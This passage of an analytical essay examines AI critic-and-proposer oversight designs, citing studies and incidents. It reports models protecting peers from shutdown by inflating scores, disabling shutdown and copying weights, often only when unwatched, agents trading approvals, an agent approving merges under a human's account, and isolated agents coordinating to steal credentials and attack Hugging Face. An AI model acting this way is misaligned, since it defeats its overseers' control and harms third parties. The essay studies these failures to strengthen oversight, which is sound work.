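Peer enforcement works only if some agent notices bad work and objects to it. Drexler's design has the same requirement, which is why his conditions include diversity among the agents. But developers often use one model for every role. The critic may then share a gap in the proposer's knowledge and miss a fault, or it may see the fault and approve the work anyway.

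### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

If each of *k* critics independently catches a fault with probability *d*, the probability that they all miss it is (1 − *d*)^*k*. With five critics and *d* = 0.6, this is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

Now suppose that a share *c* of all faults lies in a blind spot common to every critic. They all miss those faults, and they catch the rest independently as before. The probability that a fault gets past all of them becomes

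*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)^*k*.

With *c* = 0.1, five critics miss about 11% of faults instead of 1%.

| Number of critics | Missed, no shared blind spot | Missed, 10% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 46% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 16% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10% |

If a company sends 1,000 faulty plans to the five critics, all five will approve about 109 of them. The critics miss roughly nine of these by chance, and five more critics would catch almost all of those nine. The other 100 are in the blind spot, and adding more copies would not catch any of them. Because all 109 approvals are unanimous, the company cannot tell from the votes which ones to distrust.

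*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this formula to AI auditors. The formula comes from reliability engineering, where engineers use it for backup parts that can fail for a common reason, such as two pumps on one power supply. Critics that use models from different developers may still rely on the same search tool or safety filter, and a fault in it can mislead both.

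A critic with a different blind spot helps more than another copy of the same critic. Suppose the company replaces one of the five copies with a critic from another developer, which has an unrelated blind spot of the same size. The four remaining copies together miss about 12% of faults and the new critic misses 46%, so all five miss 0.12 × 0.46, or a little under 6%. That is about half the miss rate of five copies, for the same number of reviews.

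But blind spots may be related. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently from the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Some inputs were hard for everyone. If half of each developer's blind spot lies inside the other's, both models will miss 5% of faults, however many critics the company runs.

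### How much today's models have in common

The value of 0.6 for *d* is realistic. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs from real code changes. The top five findings from Claude Opus 5 covered 80% of the bugs that people had found before the change was merged, and 64% of those they found only afterwards. The second figure is the better guide to what an AI critic adds, because people had missed those bugs before the merge.

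Estimating *c* from such a test is harder. When a model misses a bug, the bug may be in its blind spot, or the model may have missed it only on that attempt. A developer could tell which by running the same model many times on the same bugs. Any bug it catches in some runs is not in its blind spot.

There is better evidence on how often different models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both had picked a wrong answer at random on four-option questions, they would have agreed a third of the time. The 60% is not an estimate of *c*, because it leaves out questions that either model got right.

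Errors overlapped more between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. A company that replaces two mediocre critics with two excellent ones therefore gets fewer errors, but the two may have a larger share of the remaining errors in common. If every model gives a wrong answer, no method of choosing among their answers will produce the right one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, finds that such joint failures limit what 67 models can gain from voting and similar methods.

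Even a panel of critics from several developers may be less varied than it looks. If *n* critics have an average correlation *ρ* between their misses, they are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent critics. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges. By this formula, their average correlation was about 0.44. If the correlation were 0.5, even an unlimited number of critics would be equivalent to only two independent ones.

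### Critics that protect the proposer

The formula assumes that a critic reports every fault it sees. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and UC Santa Cruz tested that assumption in the study Fortune covered, in which seven models protected others from shutdown. They placed each model in a fictional company as a "critic agent", which had to grade another model or manage the files containing that model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the critic did its job honestly, the other model would be shut down. Nobody told the critic to prevent the shutdown.

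All seven models sometimes protected other models from shutdown. According to Fortune, they raised the scores of poor performers above the shutdown threshold, disabled shutdown mechanisms and copied weights to other servers. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. Some critics falsified scores unless they believed people were watching, so a company that checks its critics openly may get a misleadingly good result.

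Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model. How often critics inflate reviews is more relevant to proposers and critics, but that figure does not measure it. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to complete the task and argued that its peer deserved an appeal, so its operators would at least have known that they had no review.

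*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, the conference version of the study, finds that the eight models it covers protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, though less strongly. This raises a concern about designs that rely on critics having no loyalty to the proposer. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that her team does not know the cause. It could be role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm or a real preference for preserving models.

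The result probably carries over only partly to ordinary reviews. Rejecting a code change does not normally end another model's existence, while the experiment tied every honest assessment to a shutdown. The critics also learned about their peers from documents in their environment. A designer could leave out those documents and not tell the critic who wrote the work or what a bad grade would lead to. This is an easy way to apply Drexler's condition on shared knowledge, and it would remove the information that prompted the behaviour, although a critic might still guess it.

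### When the final agent ignores a correct critic

A critic can also report a fault without changing the final answer. *The Inverse-Wisdom Law* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested this with chains of three agents. The first agent's answer contained a planted error, the second agent reviewed that answer, and the third read the answer and the review before giving the final answer. The 12,804 runs used various combinations of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often the planted error survived in some of the chains. GAIA contains general research questions, Multi-Challenge contains long conversations, and SWE-bench contains software problems.

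| First agent | Critic | Final agent | GAIA | Multi-Challenge | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Gemini | 94% | 100% | 93% |
| GPT | GPT | GPT | 23% | 33% | 84% |
| Claude | Claude | Claude | 24% | 5% | 34% |
| Gemini | Claude | Gemini | 92% | 99.6% | 73% |
| Gemini | Claude | Claude | 24% | 9% | 25% |
| Gemini | Gemini | Claude | 87% | 88% | 54% |
| GPT | GPT | Gemini | 49% | 61% | 79% |

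The all-Gemini chain did very badly, mainly because its final agent ignored the critic's corrections. On GAIA, the critic corrected the error in 66% of runs, but the final agent kept the error in about nine out of ten of those. Replacing the critic with Claude raised the rate of correct criticism to 99%, but the final Gemini agent still ignored about nine out of ten corrections, so the better critic was almost useless.

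Shehata and Li attribute this to "tribalism", a preference for answers from the same model family. Their data only partly support this. Gemini was less likely to keep an error that came from GPT on two of the three tests, which fits a preference for its own family. But it kept 61% of those errors on Multi-Challenge, even though the GPT critic had corrected every one. The all-Claude chain usually removed the error, so identical models do not always reinforce each other's mistakes. Claude was not a reliable final judge either, since it kept most of the errors on GAIA and Multi-Challenge when both earlier agents were Gemini.

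They also claim to prove that adding more agents to a group of similar models pushes the error rate towards 100%. The proof depends on a factor that supposedly doubles the error rate in such groups, but this factor seems to come from a miscalculation. Their formula needs the probability that the final agent keeps the error *given that* the critic corrected it, but they enter the share of *all* runs in which both happened.

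For the all-Gemini chain on Multi-Challenge, the critic corrected the error in 51.5% of runs, and the final agent kept the correction in all of those. Shehata and Li should have entered 100% in the formula, but they entered 51.5%. The same problem affects the runs in which the critic failed. With the conditional probabilities, the formula predicts exactly the error rate they observed, and the doubling disappears. They tested no chain longer than three agents. The table is still useful evidence about those chains, though they scored the answers by searching the text for the planted marker, which is a rough measure.

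Stronger reviewers can make this problem worse. In *The Capability Paradox* (Liu, Holz and colleagues, 2026), the "auditors" were worker agents that assessed a request and reported to a manager agent, which decided whether to act. The attacks were harmful requests that looked like legitimate professional work. Across 42,000 trials with 12 manager models, the attacks' average success rate rose from 18% with the least capable workers to 64% with the most capable. In the worst combination, it reached 94%.

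Liu and colleagues trace this to confidence. Stronger workers were more likely to judge the story legitimate and to say so assertively, and the manager took this as a reason to go ahead. In the larger of two analyses, confident wording accounted for 74% of the effect, but that analysis covered only 14 workers. Safety instructions to the workers did not reliably help.

Weak critics miss difficult faults, so this doesn't mean that developers should choose them. The manager's mistake was to treat a confident tone as evidence. A manager that required the worker to cite particular facts, and checked some of them, would have less reason to rely on the worker's tone.

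### Using critics from different models

One remedy for a shared blind spot is a critic from another developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared reviewers that shared the original conversation with reviewers that started afresh or ran on a different model. Findings overlapped by 52% between reviews by the same model and by 37% to 46% between reviews by different models. A different model therefore tends to add more new findings than a second review by the same model, but this comparison does not test whether the two models miss the same errors.

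Extra findings help only if they are correct, and a second model may simply be a better or worse reviewer than the first. To separate the effect of using different models from the effect of ability, a study would need to compare one review from each model with two reviews from the better model. If the reviews from different models still found more real errors, using different models would itself be valuable.

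*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) shows how much ability matters. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex (running on GPT-5.5) each wrote code, then had it reviewed by either the same model or the other one. Reviews could fix failing code, but they could also break working code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failures fixed | Working code broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 | +21 |
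| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 | −10 |

Claude wrote better code than Codex. Its reviews helped Codex, but Codex gained most of the same benefit from reviewing its own code. When Codex reviewed Claude's code, the results were significantly worse than with no review. This suggests that the difference between the models wasn't what mattered most, since both mixed pairs should then have done better than the pairs of copies. A company that adds a model from another developer for diversity should therefore first check that it doesn't introduce more faults than it catches.

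However, weaker auditors can also improve accuracy. In *DeepFact* (2026), three agents checked factual claims independently, and each then audited another by choosing between its own verdict and the other's. In every pairing, the verdicts after the audit were more accurate than the audited agent's original verdicts, even when the auditor was the weaker agent. Which of the two did the auditing made little difference, apparently because the evidence they had already found limited accuracy more than their skill at judging it did.

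The difference between the tasks may explain the contrast with the code reviews. A fact-checking auditor only has to choose between two verdicts, each with evidence behind it, while a code reviewer can break a working program in many ways by changing it. A weak reviewer may therefore introduce a fault that the writer had avoided.

Liu and colleagues also got a large benefit from deliberately pairing workers with unequal knowledge of a subject, which made the two less likely to believe the same false story. The attacks' success rate dropped from 53% to 2%, with almost no effect on legitimate tasks. This is the most encouraging of these results, but attackers who knew about the pairing might write stories that convince both workers.

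### Rewarding critics for opposition

Developers can also train models to oppose each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the best-known version, debate, in 2018. Two agents argue for different answers in front of a judge, who decides which agent was more truthful and useful. One agent's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by overlooking the other's mistakes. Supporters hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending it, which would make honesty the winning strategy even when the agents know far more than the judge.

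"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which a classifier had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels. It was right about 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and about 89% of the time when two opposing debaters chose them. The task had a known answer, and neither debater could change what the pixels looked like. Debaters have much more room to mislead when they argue about whether a factory is safe.

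Opposed rewards address the critic's motive, but they make the judge more important. A debater learns to say whatever the judge rewards, so both sides learn to exploit the judge's biases. Like a judge, the Gemini agents in Shehata and Li's chains read an answer and a criticism of it, and they ignored most of the correct criticism. The first two agents were not trained to debate, and trained debaters might have argued more persuasively, but a judge that discounts one side gives that side little reason to look for real faults.

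Labels can affect the judge too. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) finds that models conform more to a majority from their own assigned group than to one from another group. When the majority was wrong, a correct dissenter from the opposing group could push the model further towards the wrong answer. Reasoning step by step before answering removed most of these effects. Claimed credentials also influenced the models. A designer could therefore remove the names and credentials of the proposer and critic before the judge sees their arguments.

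*Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025) applies opposed rewards to attacks on chatbots. One model plays both an attacker, which looks for prompts that produce harmful answers, and a defender, which has to respond safely. Its instructions determine which role it plays, and it reasons privately in each. A separate model scores the result. The defender loses if it gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so it cannot win by refusing everything.

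The attacker and defender both keep learning during training. An attacker trained against a fixed defender tends to find a few attacks that work and repeat them. Here the defender learns to resist those attacks, so the attacker has to find others. Jaques reports up to 95% fewer harmful outputs than from models with standard safety training, with only a 5% increase in refusals.

This is good evidence that copies can oppose each other when their rewards conflict, but weaker evidence that they can find faults in their shared blind spots. An attacker that has never learned about some kind of harm is unlikely to try it, and the defender has the same gap because it is the same model. The attacker also gets no reward for harm that the scoring model fails to recognise, so training will not teach the defender to avoid it.

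The method also has a theoretical guarantee that the defender will respond safely to every prompt the attacker could choose if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. But training a large language model may not reach that equilibrium, and "safely" means safely according to the scoring model. The 95% is therefore more informative about the current method than the guarantee is.

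A developer could use the same approach for proposers and critics. The developer would reward the critic for each fault that an independent check confirms and penalize it for each false alarm, just as the defender is penalized for refusing harmless requests. This would work well for code, where a failing test can confirm the fault. For a factory plan, the developer might have to plant faults to know where they are, and the critic would then learn to find the sort of faults that developers think of planting.

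### Hiding the proposer's explanation

A critic that reads the proposer's reasoning before examining the work may judge the work from the proposer's point of view. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) call this "rationale-anchored review" in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the nonprofit SaferAI and elsewhere, analysed how a typical AI company might use a coding agent internally, looking for ways the safeguards could weaken even if every part worked normally.

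In this model, the agent sends the reviewer its code and explanation together. The reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code, learns what the code is supposed to do, and then tends to confirm that it does that. If the agent writes that it removed a redundant permission check, the reviewer may verify that the deletion is tidy without asking whether the check was redundant. More time wouldn't solve the problem, because a careful reviewer would still start from the agent's account.

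Carlucci and colleagues write about human reviewers, and they worked from public documents instead of observing reviews. They say they have not confirmed that the effect occurs in practice or measured its size. An AI critic might be affected less, or it might be affected more if it is a copy of the proposer and tends to accept the same reasoning.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested five AI overseers on 19 compliance decisions. Seeing a record of the procedure behind a decision changed how readily some of them objected, but had no such effect on two models from the same developer. The overseers still caught almost every violation. But they could always see a review that contradicted the decision, so the experiment could not show whether a convincing record can hide an error that nobody has pointed out. Such a record might even help a critic when the error is subtle or other evidence is incomplete.

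The best arrangement is probably to delay the explanation instead of withholding it entirely. The critic first receives the task, the code and the test results, and records its verdict. It then reads the explanation and may add objections, but must give a reason for withdrawing any. *LLMs Trust Their Own* recommends a similar order for groups, with each agent giving its judgement before it sees the others'. The agents in *DeepFact* also reached their own verdicts before auditing each other, though the experiment did not test showing them the other verdict first.

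Delaying the explanation of one change does not remove the proposer's earlier influence on the project. Carlucci and colleagues describe how an agent's code, tests and documentation gradually become the standard by which people and other agents judge its later work. If the agent wrongly believes that a permission check is redundant, it may write tests that pass without the check and document the check as unnecessary. A critic that never sees the agent's explanation will still encounter the same mistake in the files it uses to check the code. Someone other than the proposer therefore needs to write at least some of the tests, preferably before the proposer starts work.

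## How much power do critics need?

A critic might learn from independent tests that the permission check was necessary, but this protects the project only if something then stops the agent from deleting the check. The final agents in Shehata and Li's chains often ignored correct criticism, and DeepMind's whistleblowers filed accurate reports that nobody read during the run. Designers can give a critic the power to comment, open a dispute that someone must answer, block an action, sanction an agent or undo its work, or call in a human. Each power works only if the enforcement layer, the ordinary software outside the agents, carries it out.

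### Five levels of power

A critic that can only comment leaves the decision to someone else. The enforcement layer has to deliver the comment before that decision and stop the proposer from editing or deleting it. The usual failure is that the recipient ignores the comment. A comment can also do harm if an agent that reads it treats it as an instruction. PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to take approved changes through testing and into PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library. When a maintainer approves a change, the tool trusts the text visible on the page at that moment. If an untrusted person adds anything later, the tool halts. This keeps hostile text away from the model but also lets any stranger who can comment hold up a change.

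If the critic can open a dispute, the proposal has to wait for an answer. The enforcement layer needs a "pending" state that the proposer cannot end alone, and a rule about who decides whether an answer is good enough. If the proposer decides, it can reply that it has considered the objection and carry on. A critic can abuse this power by filing dozens of trivial disputes, each of which takes seconds to write and much longer to answer. A deadline limits the delay, but the proposer can win by stalling if the proposal goes ahead when time runs out, and every unanswered dispute becomes a veto if it fails instead.

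Blocking requires more of the software, because the enforcement layer has to control every route to the action. If an agent can merge a change through an unprotected route, the critic's refusal has no effect. The approval also has to apply to one exact version, or an agent could get a harmless change approved and then add a harmful line. In PyTorch's tool, a maintainer's approval covers the exact state of the code at that moment, not its earlier history.

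The software must also identify who gave each approval. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) reports a failure to do this at Bashi AI, a financial technology startup. Adam Manji, its technical lead, audited the approvals from his own account on GitHub, a service that stores code and records who approved each change. He found that during a period when every merge needed a second person's approval, a coding agent had submitted all 86 approvals that his account gave to his engineers' changes, and GitHub had recorded them as his. Of the 263 merges under this rule, 71 (27%) had no approval besides the agent's.

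Manji kept no record of which approvals he decided himself and which he left to the agent, so nobody can tell how many of the 71 a person considered. Pipeline Mag labels its article as AI-generated, so the details warrant some caution. The article recommends giving agents their own accounts, without access to the protection settings. GitHub already prevents its own Copilot agent from approving changes this way, but it doesn't prevent other companies' agents from doing so when they use a person's login.

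A critic with a veto can hold up good work through error or malice. The veto, which designers usually think of as protection against the proposer, also lets the critic demand something in return for its approval.

Sanctions and reversals take effect after the action. To undo a change, the enforcement layer needs a record of the earlier state and of all later work that depends on the change. It can restore a deleted permission check, but it cannot take back data that someone copied while the check was missing. To sanction an agent, it must also be able to identify that agent after a restart. The worst abuse of sanctions is retaliation, in which an agent accuses a critic that keeps finding faults in its work. The accuser should therefore not decide the penalty, and a temporary suspension is safer than a permanent one while the facts are unclear.

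A critic can also call in a human. The software has to hold the action, show the person the evidence as well as the agents' summary of it, and accept a reply only from that person. This power fails when people have too many cases to review. An agent could cause the overload deliberately by raising so many minor alarms that nobody gets to the serious one.

Open-source software projects already face this problem. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes "software factories" in which teams of agents sort incoming reports, reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them before a person merges the result. By late June, Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had almost 800 proposed changes waiting and over 1,000 open issues. Reviewing the proposed changes at ten minutes each would take one person about 133 hours. The agents reduce that work, but a person who merges whatever they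 approve adds little protection. It may be better to send people fewer cases and give them time to examine each one.

A critic's power depends as much on what happens by default as on what the power is called. If an action goes ahead while the critic waits for a person to respond, calling in a human only sends that person a comment.

### A veto or a vote

With several critics, the designer also has to decide how many must object before the software blocks a proposal. Suppose five independent critics each catch a bad proposal with probability 0.6 and wrongly reject a good one with probability 0.05. If any one of them can block a proposal, a bad one passes only about 1% of the time, as calculated earlier. A good proposal passes only if none of the five objects, which has probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the critics block about 23% of good proposals.

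If three critics must agree to block, a bad proposal passes when no more than two of them catch the fault. The probability is

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ ≈ 0.32.

The 5 is the number of ways to choose one objecting critic, and the 10 is the number of ways to choose two. A similar sum for good proposals gives about 0.1%. The table shows the results of all three rules, including the one in between, for 1,000 proposals, 100 of them bad.

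| Objections needed to block | Bad proposals that pass | Good proposals blocked | Out of 100 bad, pass | Out of 900 good, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 23% | 1 | 204 |
| 2 | 8.7% | 2.3% | 9 | 20 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.1% | 32 | 1 |

The best rule depends on the relative harm of the two errors. Requiring one objection instead of two to block a proposal stops about 7.7 more bad proposals but also about 183 more good ones. This is worthwhile only if letting a bad proposal through does more than about 24 times as much harm as blocking a good one. That could easily be true of a deleted permission check in a payment system, but not of a badly named variable. A majority vote is the best of the three rules only if letting a bad proposal through does less than about 0.84 times as much harm as blocking a good one, which would be unusual for a safety check.

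The proportion of bad proposals matters too. If only 10 of the 1,000 are bad, the veto stops, on average, less than one more bad proposal than the two-objection rule does, but it blocks about 202 more good ones. The veto is then the better choice only if approving a bad proposal does more than about 260 times as much harm as blocking a good one. A veto is therefore less useful when the proposer is careful, unless the rare failures would be disastrous.

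A designer can avoid some of this trade-off by letting one objection pause a proposal instead of rejecting it. With the original numbers, the five critics would pause about 99 bad proposals and 204 good ones. If a more careful reviewer then judged these 303 cases with 95% accuracy, independently of the critics, about six bad proposals would pass in total and about ten good ones would be blocked. Both figures are lower than under the two-objection rule, but this design requires 303 careful reviews.

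These results assume that the critics' errors are independent. A shared blind spot would let more bad proposals through under every rule. In the extreme case, five critics that always give the same verdict would miss 40% of bad proposals and reject 5% of good ones, whether the designer chose a veto or a vote.

The choice between a veto and majority rule also depends on how critics might be dishonest. Drexler argues for letting any single critic stop a deception, which favours the veto, since under majority rule three of five critics could let a deception through by staying silent. But one hostile critic with a veto can stop all work, while under majority rule it would need two others to join it. A designer who worries more about collusion than obstruction should prefer the veto, perhaps with a way to appeal it.

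Many software teams instead require one approval from someone other than the author of a change. This gives the assigned reviewer a veto, unless the author can choose another reviewer after a rejection. An author who tries up to five of these critics in turn gets a bad change approved unless all five catch the fault. The probability of approval is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, compared with 1% when each of the five has a veto.

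### Approvals as favours in the PyBot experiment

Hugging Face's PyBot experiment (November 2026) applied a rule of this sort to a large group of AI agents. Each change needed formal approval from an agent other than its author before it could be merged. Over nine days, the agents sent about 175,000 messages and merged more than 8,500 changes.

The agents exchanged approvals, which gave each one a reason to approve another's change regardless of its quality. Every merge could still satisfy the rule, and the record would show a proposer and a separate reviewer each time.

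Colleagues in small teams review each other's work every day, so two agents that do the same are not necessarily doing anything wrong. But a review loses its value when the verdict depends on the other agent returning the favour. Careful reviews and traded ones look the same in the record of approvals, so the 8,500 merges do not show how much checking took place.

The pace would have made it hard for people to check the changes. The agents merged one every 92 seconds on average, or about 940 a day. If critics had sent only 5% of them to a person, and each had taken ten minutes to review, that person would have had nearly eight hours of reviewing every day. Mistakes would also have been hard to undo, because a fault found after a day could have had more than 900 later changes on top of it. There were about 20 messages for each merged change, but that doesn't show that the discussion was critical.

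The server also blocked an attempt to gain administrator access. It only had to check whether the account had the necessary permission, so the reasons for the request and the goodwill of other agents made no difference. Blocking the attempt may have protected the approval rule too, since administrators can usually change such rules.

The server could enforce the requirement for a second agent just as strictly, but it could not make that agent think independently. Reviewers had the formal power to refuse a change but were given no reason to use it, and a reviewer that needed approvals for its own changes had a reason to be lenient. This is a practical example of Drexler's condition on repetition, with approvals as the reward for leniency.

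Assigning reviewers at random would weaken these exchanges. In a group of 50 agents, for example, an agent whose change was reviewed would have only a 1 in 49 chance of being assigned to review that reviewer's next change. Hiding the author's name would help further. Neither measure would stop agents from habitually approving everything, which benefits all of them without any pair having to make a deal.

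Planted faults could reveal that habit. A critic that independently catches 60% of them would approve ten in a row only about once in 10,000 times, so ten faults that a reviewer can't recognise as planted would be enough to show that it approves everything. The results could also determine which agents keep the power to approve. Agents that now lose favours by reviewing honestly would then risk losing a power they value if they approved faulty work as a favour.

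### Separating judgement from power in the Alignment Flywheel

In the PyBot arrangement, the agents that judged changes also needed approval for their own changes. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes an architecture that separates safety governance from the component that makes decisions. Governance here means deciding whether the system may carry out a proposed action, and updating the basis for those decisions over time. A proposer produces a candidate message, action or plan. A "Safety Oracle" evaluates it but has no power to stop it. An enforcement layer then applies a written policy to the Oracle's evaluation.

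The main example is an assistant that drafts a hospital's replies to patients. A patient reports dizziness after starting a new medicine, and the assistant drafts a reassuring reply with no clinical review. The Oracle returns a safety score and its uncertainty about that score. The governance system adds another measure, called audit coverage uncertainty, which is high when reviewers have examined few cases of this type. The two uncertainties can differ widely because an evaluator can be confident about a type of case that nobody has checked.

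If either uncertainty reaches its threshold, the enforcement layer holds the reply and sends the case for review. If both are below their thresholds, it allows replies that the Oracle scores as safe and blocks those scored as unsafe. It can also ask the proposer for a revision. This creates the same weakness as a choice of reviewers, since a proposer that keeps revising may eventually get a bad reply past the Oracle. The architecture partly addresses this by opening an audit case after too many rounds of blocking and revision.

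If the Oracle responds too slowly, the policy requires the enforcement layer to block high-risk actions. The layer may let other actions proceed, but it must record them and send them for later review. An attacker might therefore try to overload the Oracle to get lower-risk actions through. Repeated failures move the whole system into a restricted mode, which limits this danger but disrupts normal service.

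The rest of the architecture is meant to improve the critic. A red team searches for harmful proposals that the Oracle would approve, while a blue team monitors the running system. Verifiers check suspected failures against the written rules, a triage team groups and ranks the confirmed ones, and a refinement team prepares corrections. AI agents, people or both can fill each role.

The triage team gives priority to the red team's cases that the Oracle rates as safe with high confidence, because mistakes there would otherwise pass without review. This is a sensible way to look for the Oracle's blind spots, though a red team that runs on the same model may share them.

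Corrections are small, signed updates to the Oracle's governing state, and operators can reverse them if they cause new problems. Malomgré and Simoens call this principle "patch locality". If the hospital finds that the assistant gives unsupported advice about changing medication, it can add a correction that blocks such advice, which is much faster than retraining the assistant. But the proposer still tends to give bad advice, so safety continues to depend on the Oracle and the enforcement layer.

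Malomgré and Simoens built a working prototype of the architecture, published its code and tried it in two small demonstrations. One used an evaluator that had learned to score points in a three-dimensional space. On a grid of 8,000 points, the evaluator gave too much reward to 4,927 points away from an expert's path. Twelve rounds of updates removed all of these errors without losing any of the 783 points near the path that the evaluator was supposed to accept. A simpler method, which made every correction the same width, had not finished after 25 rounds. This demonstration had no proposer, so it tested the repair of a critic but not the critic's power over another agent.

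The other demonstration used 15 fixed cases from a simulated patient portal.

| Stage | Allowed | Blocked | Sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| After the first update | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| After the second update | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The final decisions correctly separated the safe replies from the unsafe ones. But the prototype faced the same 15 cases at each stage, so the fact that it made no referrals at the end does not show how well it would handle new cases. The Oracle was a simple stand-in that scored replies by hand-built criteria, and the proposer did not change during the experiment or try to get around the checks. Malomgré and Simoens claim only that the parts can operate together under controlled conditions, not that the system is safe for production or clinically valid. They leave the cost of human review, delays and adversaries that adapt for further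 work.

The design also gives a lot of power to whoever approves updates, since an update can change the thresholds that decide what the enforcement layer blocks. A signature on an update isn't evidence that anyone read it. Malomgré and Simoens let people decide on the rules, thresholds and releases while agents do the routine work. If a hospital instead let its agents approve each other's updates, the agents could trade approvals, as the PyBot agents did, and weaken the critic without overriding any of its objections.

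## Do limits on communication hold?

Agents can trade approvals or agree to weaken a critic only if they can reach each other, so a designer might prefer to isolate them completely. OpenAI tried this in July 2026 during a test of hacking skills, but about 1,200 of the agents it meant to isolate sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

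*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as theirs.

### How the message board began

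The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent software with a known vulnerability, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborate, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

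Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified vulnerability could not lead to the flag. One agent with such a task noticed that others were using the same internal service, and it posted a request for ideas there on the evening of July 8. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, the service had connected about 1,200 agents, none of which OpenAI had intended to communicate with each other.

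Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the software. They could apparently have submitted these flags for full marks. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI made no such check. The agents spent days trying to defeat the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that check worked.

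### How the agents divided the work

When the agent that started the board was running out of budget, it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more budget left. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to the newcomer. But even while it was active, the newcomer sent only about 10% of the assignments on the board, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, so removing it would probably not have stopped the group.

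The agents also invented rules for working together, which let an agent claim ownership of a job, tell others to hold off, or veto a proposal. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents posted the keys for checking their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages. The agents used these tools to organise their cheating, although designers recommend similar ones for keeping agents under control.

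Nothing outside the group enforced these rules, and they worked unevenly. One agent asked whether it could email a real person to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. In another case, an agent announced a risky action, waited about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came.

Some projects required agents to put their own tasks at risk. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that could end their runs. Other agents arranged for information about the scorer to be sent back after they had submitted their answers and shut down. Communication let the group use this information, which an agent working alone could not have done.

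### Why they joined and who refused

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. According to OpenAI, agents eventually ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

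Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
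| A way to reset the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

They did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If the figures are roughly right, most of the agents expected to benefit from the attack, and only a quarter were responding to an assignment. This resembles the cooperation for mutual gain that Yudkowsky predicted, though these agents began cooperating through ordinary messages, without simulating each other. But agents also often shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks, which self-interest doesn't explain.

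Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. A few others changed what they did because of ethical doubts, but they rarely stopped.

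Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. One reasoned that its task did not include reporting exposed credentials. Another noted that there was no user to notify. In DeepMind's mathematics experiment, where agents could report problems to the organisers, 24 of 100 were whistleblowers. The models and tasks also differed, so the reporting channel may not explain the contrast. But it would be easy to add a reporting channel to an isolated environment and see whether agents use it.

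### Limits of the investigation

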